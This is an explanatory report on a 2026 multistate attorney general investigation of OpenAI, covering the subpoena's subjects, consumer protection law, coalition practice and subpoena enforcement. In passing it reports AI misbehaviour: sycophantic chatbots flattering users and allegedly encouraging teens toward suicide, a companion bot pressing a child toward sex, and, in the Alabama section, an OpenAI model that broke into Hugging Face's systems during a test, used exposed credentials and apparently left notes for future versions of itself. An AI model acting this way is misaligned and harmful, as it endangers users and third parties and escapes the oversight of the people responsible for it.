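# The June 2026 Multistate Investigation of OpenAI by US State Attorneys General

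## What happened in June 2026 and what the subpoena asks for

On Friday 12 June 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James served a subpoena on OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. James acted for a coalition of, by most accounts, 42 state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states. The states want internal documents on subjects including OpenAI's advertising and how it keeps people on ChatGPT, uses their data, and treats children and older people. *The Wall Street Journal*, which had viewed the subpoena, first reported it the same day.

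In a multistate investigation, attorneys general share the work, but each keeps separate powers and can sue or settle alone. The subpoena reached OpenAI after Florida had sued the company on 1 June and OpenAI had announced a confidential filing for a public share offering on 8 June. Six months later, no published copy of the subpoena has been found, so most of what the public knows about its contents comes from one newspaper that read it.

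### The subjects

The Journal's list is the fullest. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, reprinted it on the website Political Wire. It covers:

- advertising, which could mean OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT, the advertisements people see while using it, or both;
- user engagement and retention, meaning how often and how long people use ChatGPT and whether they come back;
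- consumer data and health data, meaning whatever OpenAI collects from the people who use its products, and in particular what they disclose about their physical and mental health;
- activities related to minors and seniors, that is, to users under 18 and to older people (the list gives no age at which someone becomes a senior);
- deep learning models, the many-layered neural networks on which ChatGPT runs, a kind of software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data;
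- model sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests;
- company policies, the internal rules by which OpenAI's staff decide what to build, what to release and how the product should treat its users.

The Journal introduced these subjects with the word "including", so there may be others. Its list does not name suicide, self-harm or violence, although several of the private lawsuits against OpenAI concern them. The states could still investigate such cases under the listed subjects. For example, a conversation in which ChatGPT agreed with a despairing teenager would fall under both sycophancy and minors.

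Advertising is the most ambiguous item because the Journal gives only that one word, which could refer to how OpenAI markets ChatGPT or to the advertisements inside it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) describes the item as a demand for records on how OpenAI markets ChatGPT to children and seniors. OpenAI's reply mentioned a ban on advertising that targets children, which sounds more like a rule about advertisements inside the product. A misleading claim about ChatGPT and a badly placed advertisement within it would be different wrongs, and the evidence for them would probably be held by different teams in the company.

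The subpoena lists health data separately, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) offers a plausible reason. Conversation encourages people to disclose medical worries, distress, money troubles and family problems in a way that a traditional search engine does not. A company can therefore collect a lot of sensitive health information without intending to offer a medical service.

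The phrase "deep learning models" is so broad that it is hard to learn anything from it. Nearly everything OpenAI sells is a deep learning model or runs on one, so a literal reading would cover most of the company's technical records. The actual request is presumably narrower.

### The law behind the demand

Every US state has an attorney general, who represents the state in court and can investigate and sue companies on behalf of its residents. For example, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser has led multistate investigations of Meta and TikTok over children's well-being and obtained $31.7 million from the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs after suing it, according to *About Phil Weiser*, published by his office.

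In such cases, attorneys general usually rely on their state's consumer protection law, which lawyers call a UDAP law, short for unfair or deceptive acts or practices. These laws forbid deceptive practices and, in most states, unfair ones.

Deception is a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old when its own tests have shown otherwise. Parents who knew about the tests might have kept their child off the product, and that is enough to make the claim deceptive. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier made this kind of accusation in his lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General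 James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In a similar case, New Mexico jurors penalised Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, Meta knew that they were not (Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

A practice can be unfair even if the company says nothing false. States word the test differently, but a practice is generally unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company could be open about designing its chatbot for long conversations and still break such a law if those conversations seriously harmed some users who had no realistic way to protect themselves. The company would have more trouble arguing that a user could reasonably have avoided the harm if the user was a child, or an adult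 with a delusion that the chatbot kept confirming.

Among the subjects in the subpoena, advertising and promises about data fit a deception claim well. Engagement and sycophancy seem to fit an unfairness claim better, since OpenAI may never have promised users that ChatGPT would disagree with them. Both theories give the states a reason to demand internal documents, because they need the company's own files, not just its advertisements and published policies, to learn what its staff had measured, when they measured it and what they then decided.

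The coalition is very likely relying on consumer protection law, but this is an inference. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer's commentary from The Innovation Attorney, placed the subpoena under state consumer protection (UDAP) statutes, but the first news agency reports named no statute. Other cases support the inference. Before the subpoena, Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted a marked rise in state enforcement against chatbots during 2026, and the states that have since sued OpenAI have used these laws. The coalition might also use state privacy statutes for the questions about data.

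Attorneys general issue an investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, before any lawsuit, to find out whether a company broke the law. It is neither a charge, which accuses someone of a crime, nor a finding, which a judge or jury makes after hearing both sides. The rough civil counterpart of a charge is a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit and sets out what the state believes the company did. So far the coalition has not publicly accused OpenAI of anything, as far as any report shows, and no court has weighed any of its evidence. Tom's Hardware likewise described the subpoena as a way of gathering information, and inferred from its breadth that the states are examining both OpenAI's business practices and the safety of its systems.

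### OpenAI's first response

Within hours, on Friday evening, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and meant to "engage constructively with their offices". On Saturday the company confirmed that it had received the subpoena the day before, according to a *New York Times* report cited in ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. On Monday it confirmed again that it was working with the states, according to Miller's *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex.

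OpenAI gave the Associated Press a longer statement, quoted in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI wrote that "today's ChatGPT" gives more protection to minors and to people in difficult situations, and directs them to real-world resources and trusted human contacts. The company said it had built age prediction software, which estimates from an account's use whether its holder is under 18. It said it had also released tools for parents to guide their children's use of AI and disallowed advertising that targets children.

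These measures relate to the part of the subpoena about minors and, to a lesser degree, to advertising. In the passages Condon quoted, OpenAI offered nothing specific on health data, older users or its efforts to keep people coming back. The word "today's" also limits the reply to the present, while investigators who ask for internal documents are usually interested in the past: which protections existed in an earlier year, what staff knew then about their gaps, and what the company was telling the public. A good safeguard in June 2026 would not answer a complaint about 2024, although it might well affect what changes a state still demanded. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not say when it introduced the protections or how they work.

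OpenAI also declined to identify the states involved. The Next Web reported that the company declined to identify the specific topics as well, which seems to conflict with the ABA Journal's report that OpenAI acknowledged on Saturday that the states had asked about user data, the safety of minors and advertising. OpenAI may have confirmed only what had already been reported, or it may have given different answers on different days.

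The attorneys general said less publicly than OpenAI did. On Friday 12 June, Méndez and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, that nobody had publicly announced the investigation. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general for details on Saturday 13 June, and none had answered when Condon's report appeared that afternoon, though a few hours without a reply on a weekend would mean little by itself.

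### How solid the reports are

OpenAI confirmed that the subpoena exists, but the accounts of its contents are second-hand. *OpenAI Faces Multistate Regulatory Probe and Florida Lawsuit*, an article on the trade site Techstrong.ai, attributed its account to documents that the Journal had viewed. The Journal is unlikely to have invented a subject, though it may well have condensed several pages of requests into a few words. Its sourcing for the coalition itself was weaker. The passage that Goddard reprinted attributes the news that a group of states had opened an investigation to "people familiar with the matter."

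One person, who declined to be identified, told Méndez and Seetharaman of Reuters that New York's attorney general had sent the subpoena, and described nearly the same subjects as the Journal did. This only partly corroborates the Journal's report, since the same person may have spoken to both newsrooms. The Reuters list doesn't include sycophancy, so the evidence for that subject is the Journal's reading and the many articles that repeat it. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press reported how long OpenAI had to reply, how far back the states' questions go or how many separate requests the states made.

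Later accounts are mostly more confident than the original reports, and some contain errors. The Next Web dated the Journal's report to Thursday, a day before James served the subpoena. Hoodline's *New York Legal Blitz Puts San Francisco’s OpenAI on the Hot Seat* (2026), which is labeled "AI Assisted", describes a demand for slides, metrics, internal notes and memos. Neither the Journal's list nor the agency reports mention these items, though such a subpoena might request them. Accounts also differ on which states are leading the investigation. The ABA Journal, again relying on *The New York Times*, put New York and Colorado among the leading states, while ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* names New York and California.

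*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) called the inquiry the broadest that any state government has launched against an AI company. The Innovation Attorney called it the broadest coordinated state action of its kind in American history. They may be right, but these are large claims to make about a subpoena that the public has not seen. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small site, was more careful than most. It attributed the size of the coalition, New York's leadership and the scope of the subpoena to the Journal, and noted that no official source had confirmed these details and that there was no official press release.

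### Where the inquiry stands in December 2026

The inquiry was still running in mid-October, based on a single sentence in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. Platformer wrote there on 14 October that 42 states led by New York "are investigating" the company over product safety and privacy. No later report found gives the text of the subpoena or an official confirmation from any of the states. No report was found of a lawsuit or settlement by the coalition as a group, or of a decision to close the case. The lack of reports doesn't prove that the states have been idle, since attorneys general can work for months without commenting publicly. They can also drop an inquiry without announcing it.

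Two other state actions against OpenAI, an Alabama investigation and a multistate letter, are easy to confuse with this one. The Alabama Attorney General's Office opened its investigation in August 2026 under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, after OpenAI's tests had led to a hacking incident. It published its subpoena and the letter, in which a coalition of states had demanded a halt to those tests. Alabama's subpoena shows that an attorney general there can choose to publish such a document, but it doesn't show how New York's is worded.

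The second is the group of lawsuits that eight states filed on 14 October, each in its own courts and under its own consumer protection law (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Those complaints contain accusations that a court can test. Platformer mentioned the New York-led investigation separately, as still under way, and no report found describes the lawsuits as its result. As of December, the joint inquiry is most likely still open, with the states still collecting or reading documents.

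## How the states formed a coalition, and how many joined

A multistate investigation is an arrangement among separate attorney general offices, which usually keep its terms private. It is not a legal entity and has no joint office, permanent staff or power to sue. The states investigating OpenAI have published nothing about their arrangement, so the best guides to it are the way attorneys general normally run such inquiries and two letters that most of them sent to AI companies in 2025.

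### How states organise a joint inquiry

A few attorney general offices usually start a multistate investigation. The lawyers in their consumer protection divisions know one another from earlier cases. When one office learns of a problem from complaints, news reports or a private lawsuit, its staff ask colleagues in other states whether they have seen the same thing. Those who are interested compare what they have and check whether their own statutes cover the conduct. The Innovation Attorney describes a pattern in which one lead attorney general then coordinates, the members pool their facts, and a single subpoena produces evidence for all of them.

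Large inquiries tend to have several lead states, which form an executive committee. The committee's lawyers draft the requests, read most of the documents, question witnesses and negotiate with the company. They brief the other members on regular calls. Some members contribute a good deal, while others do little until there is a settlement to consider. In a coalition of 42, the number of states with lawyers reading OpenAI's emails might therefore be closer to half a dozen.

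Before sharing anything sensitive, the offices normally sign a common-interest agreement. A lawyer who shows a confidential memo to an outsider risks losing the right to withhold it from the other side in court. The agreement records that the states share a legal interest, which helps preserve that right when, say, New York sends its analysis to Utah. It usually also forbids members to discuss the inquiry in public and requires them to warn the others if someone files a public records request. Such a ban may be one reason the attorneys general have said so little since June.

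The states need a further arrangement to share OpenAI's own documents. New York issued its subpoena under New York law, which requires OpenAI to respond to New York. Other states can issue their own subpoenas, or OpenAI can agree to let New York share the documents if the recipients keep them confidential. Companies often agree to this because they then have to search their files only once.

The states also have to pay for experts and for software to search millions of pages. An inquiry into ChatGPT might need computer scientists who can interpret training records and psychologists who can judge how a conversation would affect a distressed teenager. Few attorney general offices employ such people. The members can divide the bill, or the lead states can pay it and try to recover the money in a settlement.

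The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) supports multistate investigations but does not run them, and it has no power to subpoena or sue anyone. Its members are the attorneys general of the states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. It trains their staff, hosts the meetings where many joint cases begin, helps fund some of those cases, and circulates letters for signature. According to The Innovation Attorney, NAAG published an analysis in February 2025 of how existing state laws apply to AI products, which identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection statutes as the main tools. The commentary calls the June subpoena "that analysis executed", but it offers no evidence that the coalition used the analysis.

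An attorney general can leave a coalition at any time but normally still has to keep the group's confidential information secret. Twenty states and the District of Columbia filed an antitrust suit against Microsoft in May 1998, for example, and South Carolina withdrew that December. The coalition split in November 2001, when nine states accepted a settlement, while nine others and the District of Columbia rejected it and continued litigating.

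In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's Office followed a joint letter to OpenAI with its own subpoena. It is unknown whether Alabama also belongs to the coalition led by New York.

### Why a state joins, and what it gives up

A small state benefits from joining mostly because it gains resources. An office with a handful of consumer protection lawyers could hardly take on a company of OpenAI's size alone, but membership gives it access to shared evidence and expertise. A large state like New York could manage alone, but it gains bargaining power by joining. A company might withdraw a feature in one state and keep offering it elsewhere, which is much harder when most of the country is making the same demand. The company can also benefit, since one negotiation can settle its dispute with dozens of governments.

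The main disadvantage of a coalition is that it moves slowly, because the lead states have to consult the others before important steps and each attorney general has to approve any settlement for their own state. Members also have to compromise because their statutes and aims differ. One office may want a large payment, while another cares more about changes to the product. An attorney general who believes children are in danger now may find the pace hard to defend, and one who is running for higher office may want sole credit for a case.

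An inquiry can outlast the terms of the attorneys general who began it. Phil Weiser of Colorado, reportedly one of the leaders of this inquiry, has reached his state's two-term limit and leaves office in January 2027.

State attorneys general have so far divided less by party on AI than on most subjects. Weaver, Cease and Kromm (2026) found in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* that attorneys general worked across party lines on AI in 2025, even as a number of Democrats jointly challenged the Trump administration in disputes that tended to be partisan. The two letters to AI companies fit this pattern, as two Republicans and two Democrats led each one.

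The reported leaders of the OpenAI inquiry are all Democrats. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI separately in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. This could be the beginning of a partisan split, but the evidence is weak because no full list of the inquiry's leaders is public, and a Republican may well be among them.

### The two letters of 2025

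On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve AI companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), internal Meta documents had shown that the company allowed its AI assistant to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The signatories also cited allegations that other chatbots had encouraged teenagers towards suicide and murder.

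Their demands were fairly general. They wanted companies to act with integrity and caution wherever young people might use their products, to write guardrails against sexualising children into their AI policies, and to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator." Iowa's announcement mentions no deadline. The attorneys general of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina sponsored the letter.

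The second letter was longer and much more specific. The Attorneys General (2025) dated it 9 December and addressed it to the same twelve companies and to Character Technologies, which ran the companion chatbot service Character.AI. They complained of sycophantic and delusional outputs. They called a model sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users or feeding their anger. They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which a chatbot pretends to be a person.

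The letter links such outputs to several deaths, including the suicide of a 16-year-old in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut in which ChatGPT reportedly played a part. Its evidence about children is less directly relevant to OpenAI, because most of the conversations it describes come from an advocacy group's research on Character.AI. In one, a bot posing as a 21-year-old pressed a 12-year-old girl towards sex. The attorneys general presented these conversations as an industry-wide problem without showing that each company's product behaved that way.

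The attorneys general named four duties under state law: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They also said that a chatbot might break criminal law by encouraging a crime or pushing someone to suicide, and that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. They warned that companies that failed to add adequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws."

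Sixteen numbered demands followed. By subject, the attorneys general wanted each company to:

- test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and commit publicly to releasing the results before each launch;
- write policies on such outputs and train the people who rate the model's answers, because those ratings help to shape its behaviour;
- write policies against dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate users, for example to keep them on a product for longer;
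- keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to raise revenue, name the executives responsible, and tie staff and leadership performance measures to safety as well as to growth;
- give employees and contractors a protected way to raise concerns, and users a clear way to complain;
- accept independent audits that state and federal regulators can review, share regular assessments of child safety with them, and let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish what they find without the company's approval;
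- show a permanent warning on the screen where people type, and tell users directly if they have been exposed to a harmful output;
- keep a public log of incidents and corrections, with response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs, and publish statistics on complaints;
- report publicly on datasets and on the areas where a model might show bias, sycophancy or delusions;
- recall a product if the company cannot stop the dangerous outputs;
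- prevent unlawful outputs to children's accounts that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents, and fit conversations to the user's age;
- publish a protocol for when it will alert parents, police or mental health professionals to conversations about illegal drugs, threats of violence or self-harm.

Several of these would be difficult to carry out. A recall would cut off everyone who uses the model safely, even though withdrawing software from a website is far easier than taking back a car from its owner. A company with a duty to notify each user exposed to a sycophantic answer would need to detect such answers reliably. The definition of a delusional output covers anything false, so it includes ordinary factual mistakes, which every chatbot makes.

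The companies had until 16 January 2026, a little over five weeks, to confirm that they would make the changes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* says the signatories also asked the companies to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which led the effort with West Virginia and Massachusetts.

No reply to either letter from OpenAI or any other company has come to light, nor has any statement from the attorneys general about which companies met the deadline. The age prediction and parental tools that OpenAI cited in June 2026 partly meet the demand to fit conversations to a user's age, but that doesn't show that the company adopted them because of the letter or accepted any of the other demands.

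A company could legally ignore the letters, unlike a subpoena. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong said at the time that he expected his colleagues to "remain active and engaged on this in the coming year" (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025).

The subpoena came almost five months after the January deadline, and its reported subjects overlap heavily with those of the December letter: sycophancy, keeping users on the product, children, older people and internal policies. The states may have found OpenAI's answer unsatisfactory, or they may have planned to demand documents whatever it said, since a promise to improve would not show what the company had known or done before.

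### Who leads the OpenAI inquiry

New York's role is the best established fact about the coalition, because both the Journal and an anonymous source cited by Méndez and Seetharaman said New York sent the subpoena. The New York attorney general's office did not immediately respond to a reporter's question about it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports* (2026).

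The ABA Journal names Colorado as a leader alongside New York, while ConsumerAffairs names California. Both could be right if the executive committee includes all three states. Colorado has the better evidence, because the claim goes back to *The New York Times*, which did its own reporting, while ConsumerAffairs gives no source. California is plausible because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI's chatbot Grok in January, but a writer might easily have assumed its role for the same reasons.

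None of these three states led either of the 2025 letters, though New York and Colorado signed both. So even if the inquiry grew out of the letters, different offices seem to be leading it.

### Where the number 42 comes from

The earliest traceable dated report of the figure of 42 is Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026). Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, was carrying a story from the Turkish agency Anadolu, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. The story is timestamped 11:26 a.m. on 13 June. If that is Malaysian time, it was 11:26 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, in New York, so the figure was circulating within hours of the Journal's report.

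Other journalists who covered the story that weekend gave no number. Reuters, relaying the same Journal report, wrote of "a coalition". Méndez and Seetharaman, who had their own source, also gave no figure. Condon, for the Associated Press, wrote "several states", and the ABA Journal, drawing on the *Times*, also used "several". Forty-two would be more than four-fifths of the states, so a reporter who knew that this many attorneys general had joined would probably have given the number. Tom's Hardware put 42 in its headline but gave no figure in the article. The Next Web stated the number as fact, but also reported that OpenAI had declined to identify the states.

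The number 42 may have come from the December letter, which had 42 signatories. TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*, a longer version of the Anadolu story, cites the Journal for both the subpoena and a letter. It first attributes the subpoena to a coalition of 42, then reports that "the 42 state attorneys general" had sent OpenAI and its competitors a letter. The words it quotes from that letter appear in the December text. So the Journal seems to have discussed the subpoena and the December letter in the same article, and a hurried reader could have mistaken the letter's signatories for the members of the coalition behind the subpoena.

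The two groups are probably not identical if California belongs to the inquiry. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's list of the 42 December signatories contains 38 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, but not California. If the inquiry also has 42 members and California is one of them, at least one December signatory did not join.

| | August 2025 letter | December 2025 letter | June 2026 subpoena |
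|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | 44 | 42 | 42 reported, unconfirmed |
| States among them | 42 | 38 | unknown |
| Other members | American Samoa, Northern Mariana Islands | District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico, US Virgin Islands | unknown |
| Leaders | Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina | Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia, Massachusetts | New York; Colorado and California in conflicting reports |
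| California | signed | did not sign | a leader, according to one report |

However, a matching total is weak evidence of a mistake, because large coalitions of attorneys general are often about this size. Of the August letter's 44 signatories, 42 represented states. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* notes that 42 attorneys general also joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Across the two letters, 47 states signed at least once, all except Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin. New York could easily have found 41 partners among the offices that had already complained to OpenAI in writing.

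Anadolu and Tech Jacks Solutions also credited the figure of 42 to the Journal, which may have reported it. Platformer was still using it in October. These later articles add little evidence, since none names a source for the number other than the Journal or lists the members. There is good evidence that New York leads a group of several states, and 42 is a plausible size for that group, but neither the states nor OpenAI has publicly verified the number.

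Reports use "states" and "attorneys general" interchangeably, so the 42 members may not all be states. Nine states have sued OpenAI on their own, Florida in June and eight more in October, which leaves 41 that have not. If all 42 members are states, at least one of the nine must have been in the coalition, and either sued without waiting for the joint inquiry or joined it after suing. If the total includes the District of Columbia or any of the territories, as it did in December, all nine could have stayed out from the start.

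## What the states can compel OpenAI to hand over, and how it can object

The states can demand nearly any OpenAI records that bear on a possible breach of their consumer protection laws, but only a court can force the company to hand them over. New York's attorney general can issue a subpoena without a judge's permission, but if OpenAI refuses to comply, she has to ask a judge to order it to. New York, California and Colorado endorsed this account in October 2025, when they joined Massachusetts, Washington and 18 others in filing the *Brief for the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, the State of Washington* in a US Supreme Court case about such subpoenas. The brief calls subpoenas the "workhorses of state civil investigations" and says most recipients simply produce what the state wants.

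### New York's two statutes

No report names the statutes that James cited in June, but New York has two that fit. The older is subdivision 12 of New York Executive Law's *§ 63. General duties* (2025), which lawyers call 63(12). It applies to anyone who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business, or who shows "persistent fraud or illegality". Fraud includes deception, concealment and false promises, and New York courts do not require proof that the company meant to deceive. An act counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single misleading statement to all ChatGPT users would qualify. Because the statute also covers illegality, the attorney general can use it to enforce other laws.

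According to Allen and Vacco's *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (2024), the legislature enacted 63(12) in 1956, and it remained obscure until James used it to sue Donald Trump. She has also used it against nursing homes and debt relief companies. The subdivision also lets her take evidence and issue subpoenas, even after she has sued. New York could therefore sue over children's safety, for example, and keep demanding documents about health data.

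The second statute is New York General Business Law's *§ 349. Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026). It prohibited only deception until 17 February 2026, when a 2025 law, the FAIR Business Practices Act, added unfair and abusive practices. On 27 March, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that tied the definition of unfairness to the federal one and removed a clause that would have let the attorney general act against practices not aimed at consumers (Hinshaw, *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act*). This narrowing matters little for ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of consumers use, though it might protect some of OpenAI's dealings with business customers.

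A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with someone's ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person who does not understand the risks, cannot protect their own interests, or reasonably relies on the company to act in those interests. The reliance provision could apply to a user who treated ChatGPT as a counsellor, although OpenAI would dispute that such reliance was reasonable. Only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive practices under this statute, while private citizens are limited to suing over deception.

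The new provisions probably do not cover conduct before 17 February 2026, because New York courts presume that a law creating new liability applies only from its effective date. For decisions OpenAI made in 2024 or 2025, New York would have to rely on 63(12) and the older ban on deception. The state can still demand documents from those years, which may show what the company knew when it made later decisions.

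Before suing under section 349, the attorney general normally has to notify the company and give it ten calendar days to argue against a suit. The March amendments lengthened this period from five business days. OpenAI would probably learn of a New York lawsuit under this section before the public did, unless James wanted an urgent court order and decided that a warning would harm the public interest.

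### California, Colorado and the test in court

California's Government Code lets the head of any state department issue subpoenas on matters within the department's jurisdiction. As head of the state's Department of Justice, the attorney general can use this power to demand documents, testimony and written answers. The code sets no minimum level of suspicion, and it makes it a misdemeanour for an official to disclose the material improperly. In May 2024 Attorney General Rob Bonta asked a court to make the Plastics Industry Association and the American Chemistry Council comply fully with subpoenas, which Massachusetts, Washington and 18 others cite as an example.

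Colorado's Consumer Protection Act sets a higher threshold on paper. The attorney general needs reasonable cause to believe that someone has engaged in a deceptive trade practice before demanding a sworn written statement or examining people under oath. In practice, published complaints and court filings can usually provide that cause.

If a dispute reaches court, the judge decides whether the demand is valid, not whether the company broke the law. Under *United States v. Morton Salt*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision that many state courts follow, the judge asks whether the agency has authority to conduct the inquiry, whether the demand is too indefinite, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court added that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. New York judges presume that the attorney general is acting in good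 faith, but they want to see some factual basis for the inquiry and a reasonable connection between its subject and the documents demanded.

New York could easily show a factual basis for investigating ChatGPT, since families have filed lawsuits over deaths and the attorneys general listed several incidents in their December 2025 letter. A motion to throw out the whole subpoena would probably fail. OpenAI would have a better chance of defeating individual requests.

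### From service to sworn testimony

The process starts with service, the formal delivery of the subpoena. From then at the latest, OpenAI must preserve anything that might be relevant, which means telling staff not to delete messages and switching off automatic deletion. This duty can conflict with OpenAI's promise to erase chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. In 2025 the judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to keep such chats, and the order stayed in force for several months. It is not known whether the June subpoena requires anything similar.

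Recipients usually negotiate next, trying to narrow the requests and objecting to the burden or relevance of particular ones. They go to a state court only if talks fail, as the law firm Sidley explains in *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*. New York's procedural rules require a company to ask the attorney general to withdraw or change a subpoena before asking a judge to quash (cancel) it.

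Most of the bargaining is about whose files the company will search, for what years and with which search terms. For a question about engagement, the states might want the emails of thirty product managers and researchers from 2023 onwards. A search for "retention" would find discussions of how to keep users coming back, but also every memo on data retention and staff retention. Lawyers test the terms on a sample of documents, count the irrelevant results and adjust the terms. These choices can matter more than the wording of the subpoena, because the states won't receive documents that the searches miss.

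The company then hands over documents in batches, often over many months. Investigators tend to ask first for documents that are easy to find, such as organisation charts, written policies and board presentations, and use them to decide whose emails to read. If OpenAI withholds a document because it contains legal advice, the company normally has to list it in a privilege log, with the date, author, recipients and reason for withholding it. The states can challenge any entry.

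Attorneys general can also question employees under oath, usually once they have enough documents to ask good questions. A product manager might have to explain why a launch went ahead after a colleague objected. Under section 63(13) of New York's Executive Law, the state's attorney general can prosecute a witness for lying in one of her investigations.

If OpenAI ignored the subpoena, New York's procedural rules would make it liable for a penalty of at most $50, plus any damages its refusal caused. If a judge then ordered it to comply and it still refused, it would be in contempt of court and could face more serious consequences. In April 2022 a New York judge fined Trump $10,000 a day for failing to comply with a subpoena from James, and he paid $110,000.

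OpenAI also risks public disclosure of the documents it gives New York. New York's Freedom of Information Law exempts trade secrets and records whose release would interfere with a law enforcement investigation, but other states' public records laws differ. Any office that receives a copy might have to answer a records request under its own state's law, so OpenAI has good reason to insist on a confidentiality agreement before New York shares anything. Confidential material often becomes public when states sue. The attorneys general who sued Meta in October 2023 first published a heavily redacted complaint, and most of the redactions were removed a month later.

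### Alabama's subpoena as an example

*Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) shows how a state drafts such a demand, although it belongs to a separate inquiry. A *subpoena duces tecum* demands documents. Alabama sent this one after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. The state wants to learn whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke consumer protection law, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

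The subpoena has 14 definitions and 16 requests. The state signed it on 20 August 2026 and sent it by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel. The deadline was 10 a.m. on 14 September, 25 days after the signing.

The definitions broaden the requests. "OpenAI" means six named companies and all their employees, board members and affiliates. A "document" can be a draft, and a copy with a handwritten note on it counts as a separate document. "Relating to" means "relevant in any way to the subject matter in question". Alabama even defines "and" and "or" in a way meant "to render these Requests as broad as possible".

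The instructions make it harder for OpenAI to avoid answering. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must describe the document and explain where it went. If someone destroyed it, OpenAI must name that person and give the reason. The company must also supply about 60 pieces of metadata for each file, including when it was created, who last changed it and who received a blind copy. An investigator can use these details to show whether an executive received a warning before a launch. Someone at OpenAI must swear that the search was complete and the company concealed nothing.

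Some of the text is clearly standard wording. The form for the sworn statement is preprinted with the year 2025, and an appendix forbids OpenAI to redact any part of a document, although the instructions allow it to redact privileged passages. Lawyers would normally resolve such contradictions by phone.

The requests differ a good deal in how much usable evidence they would probably produce:

| Requests | What Alabama wants | Likely value as evidence |
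|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | Names of the staff and computer systems involved in the intrusion | High: identifies witnesses and the places to search |
| 4 | Material on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion | High: dated messages show who knew what, and when |
| 5, 6 | A written description of the safety measures for the test, and the documents behind it | High: the state can check the company's account against its files |
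| 8, 9 | Names of everyone who raised a concern about the safety of any model test, and the related documents | High if narrowed: could reveal earlier warnings |
| 14 | Policies for safe testing, and any concerns that such policies were lacking | High: shows the standard OpenAI set for itself |
| 11, 12, 15 | Other cases of models breaking into systems or using exposed credentials | Medium: could show a pattern, but the requests overlap |
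| 10 | Documents sufficient to establish the damage | Medium: a manageable request, but the victims hold much of the evidence |
| 13 | Notes that a model apparently left for future versions of itself | Low for a consumer case, though of interest to safety researchers |
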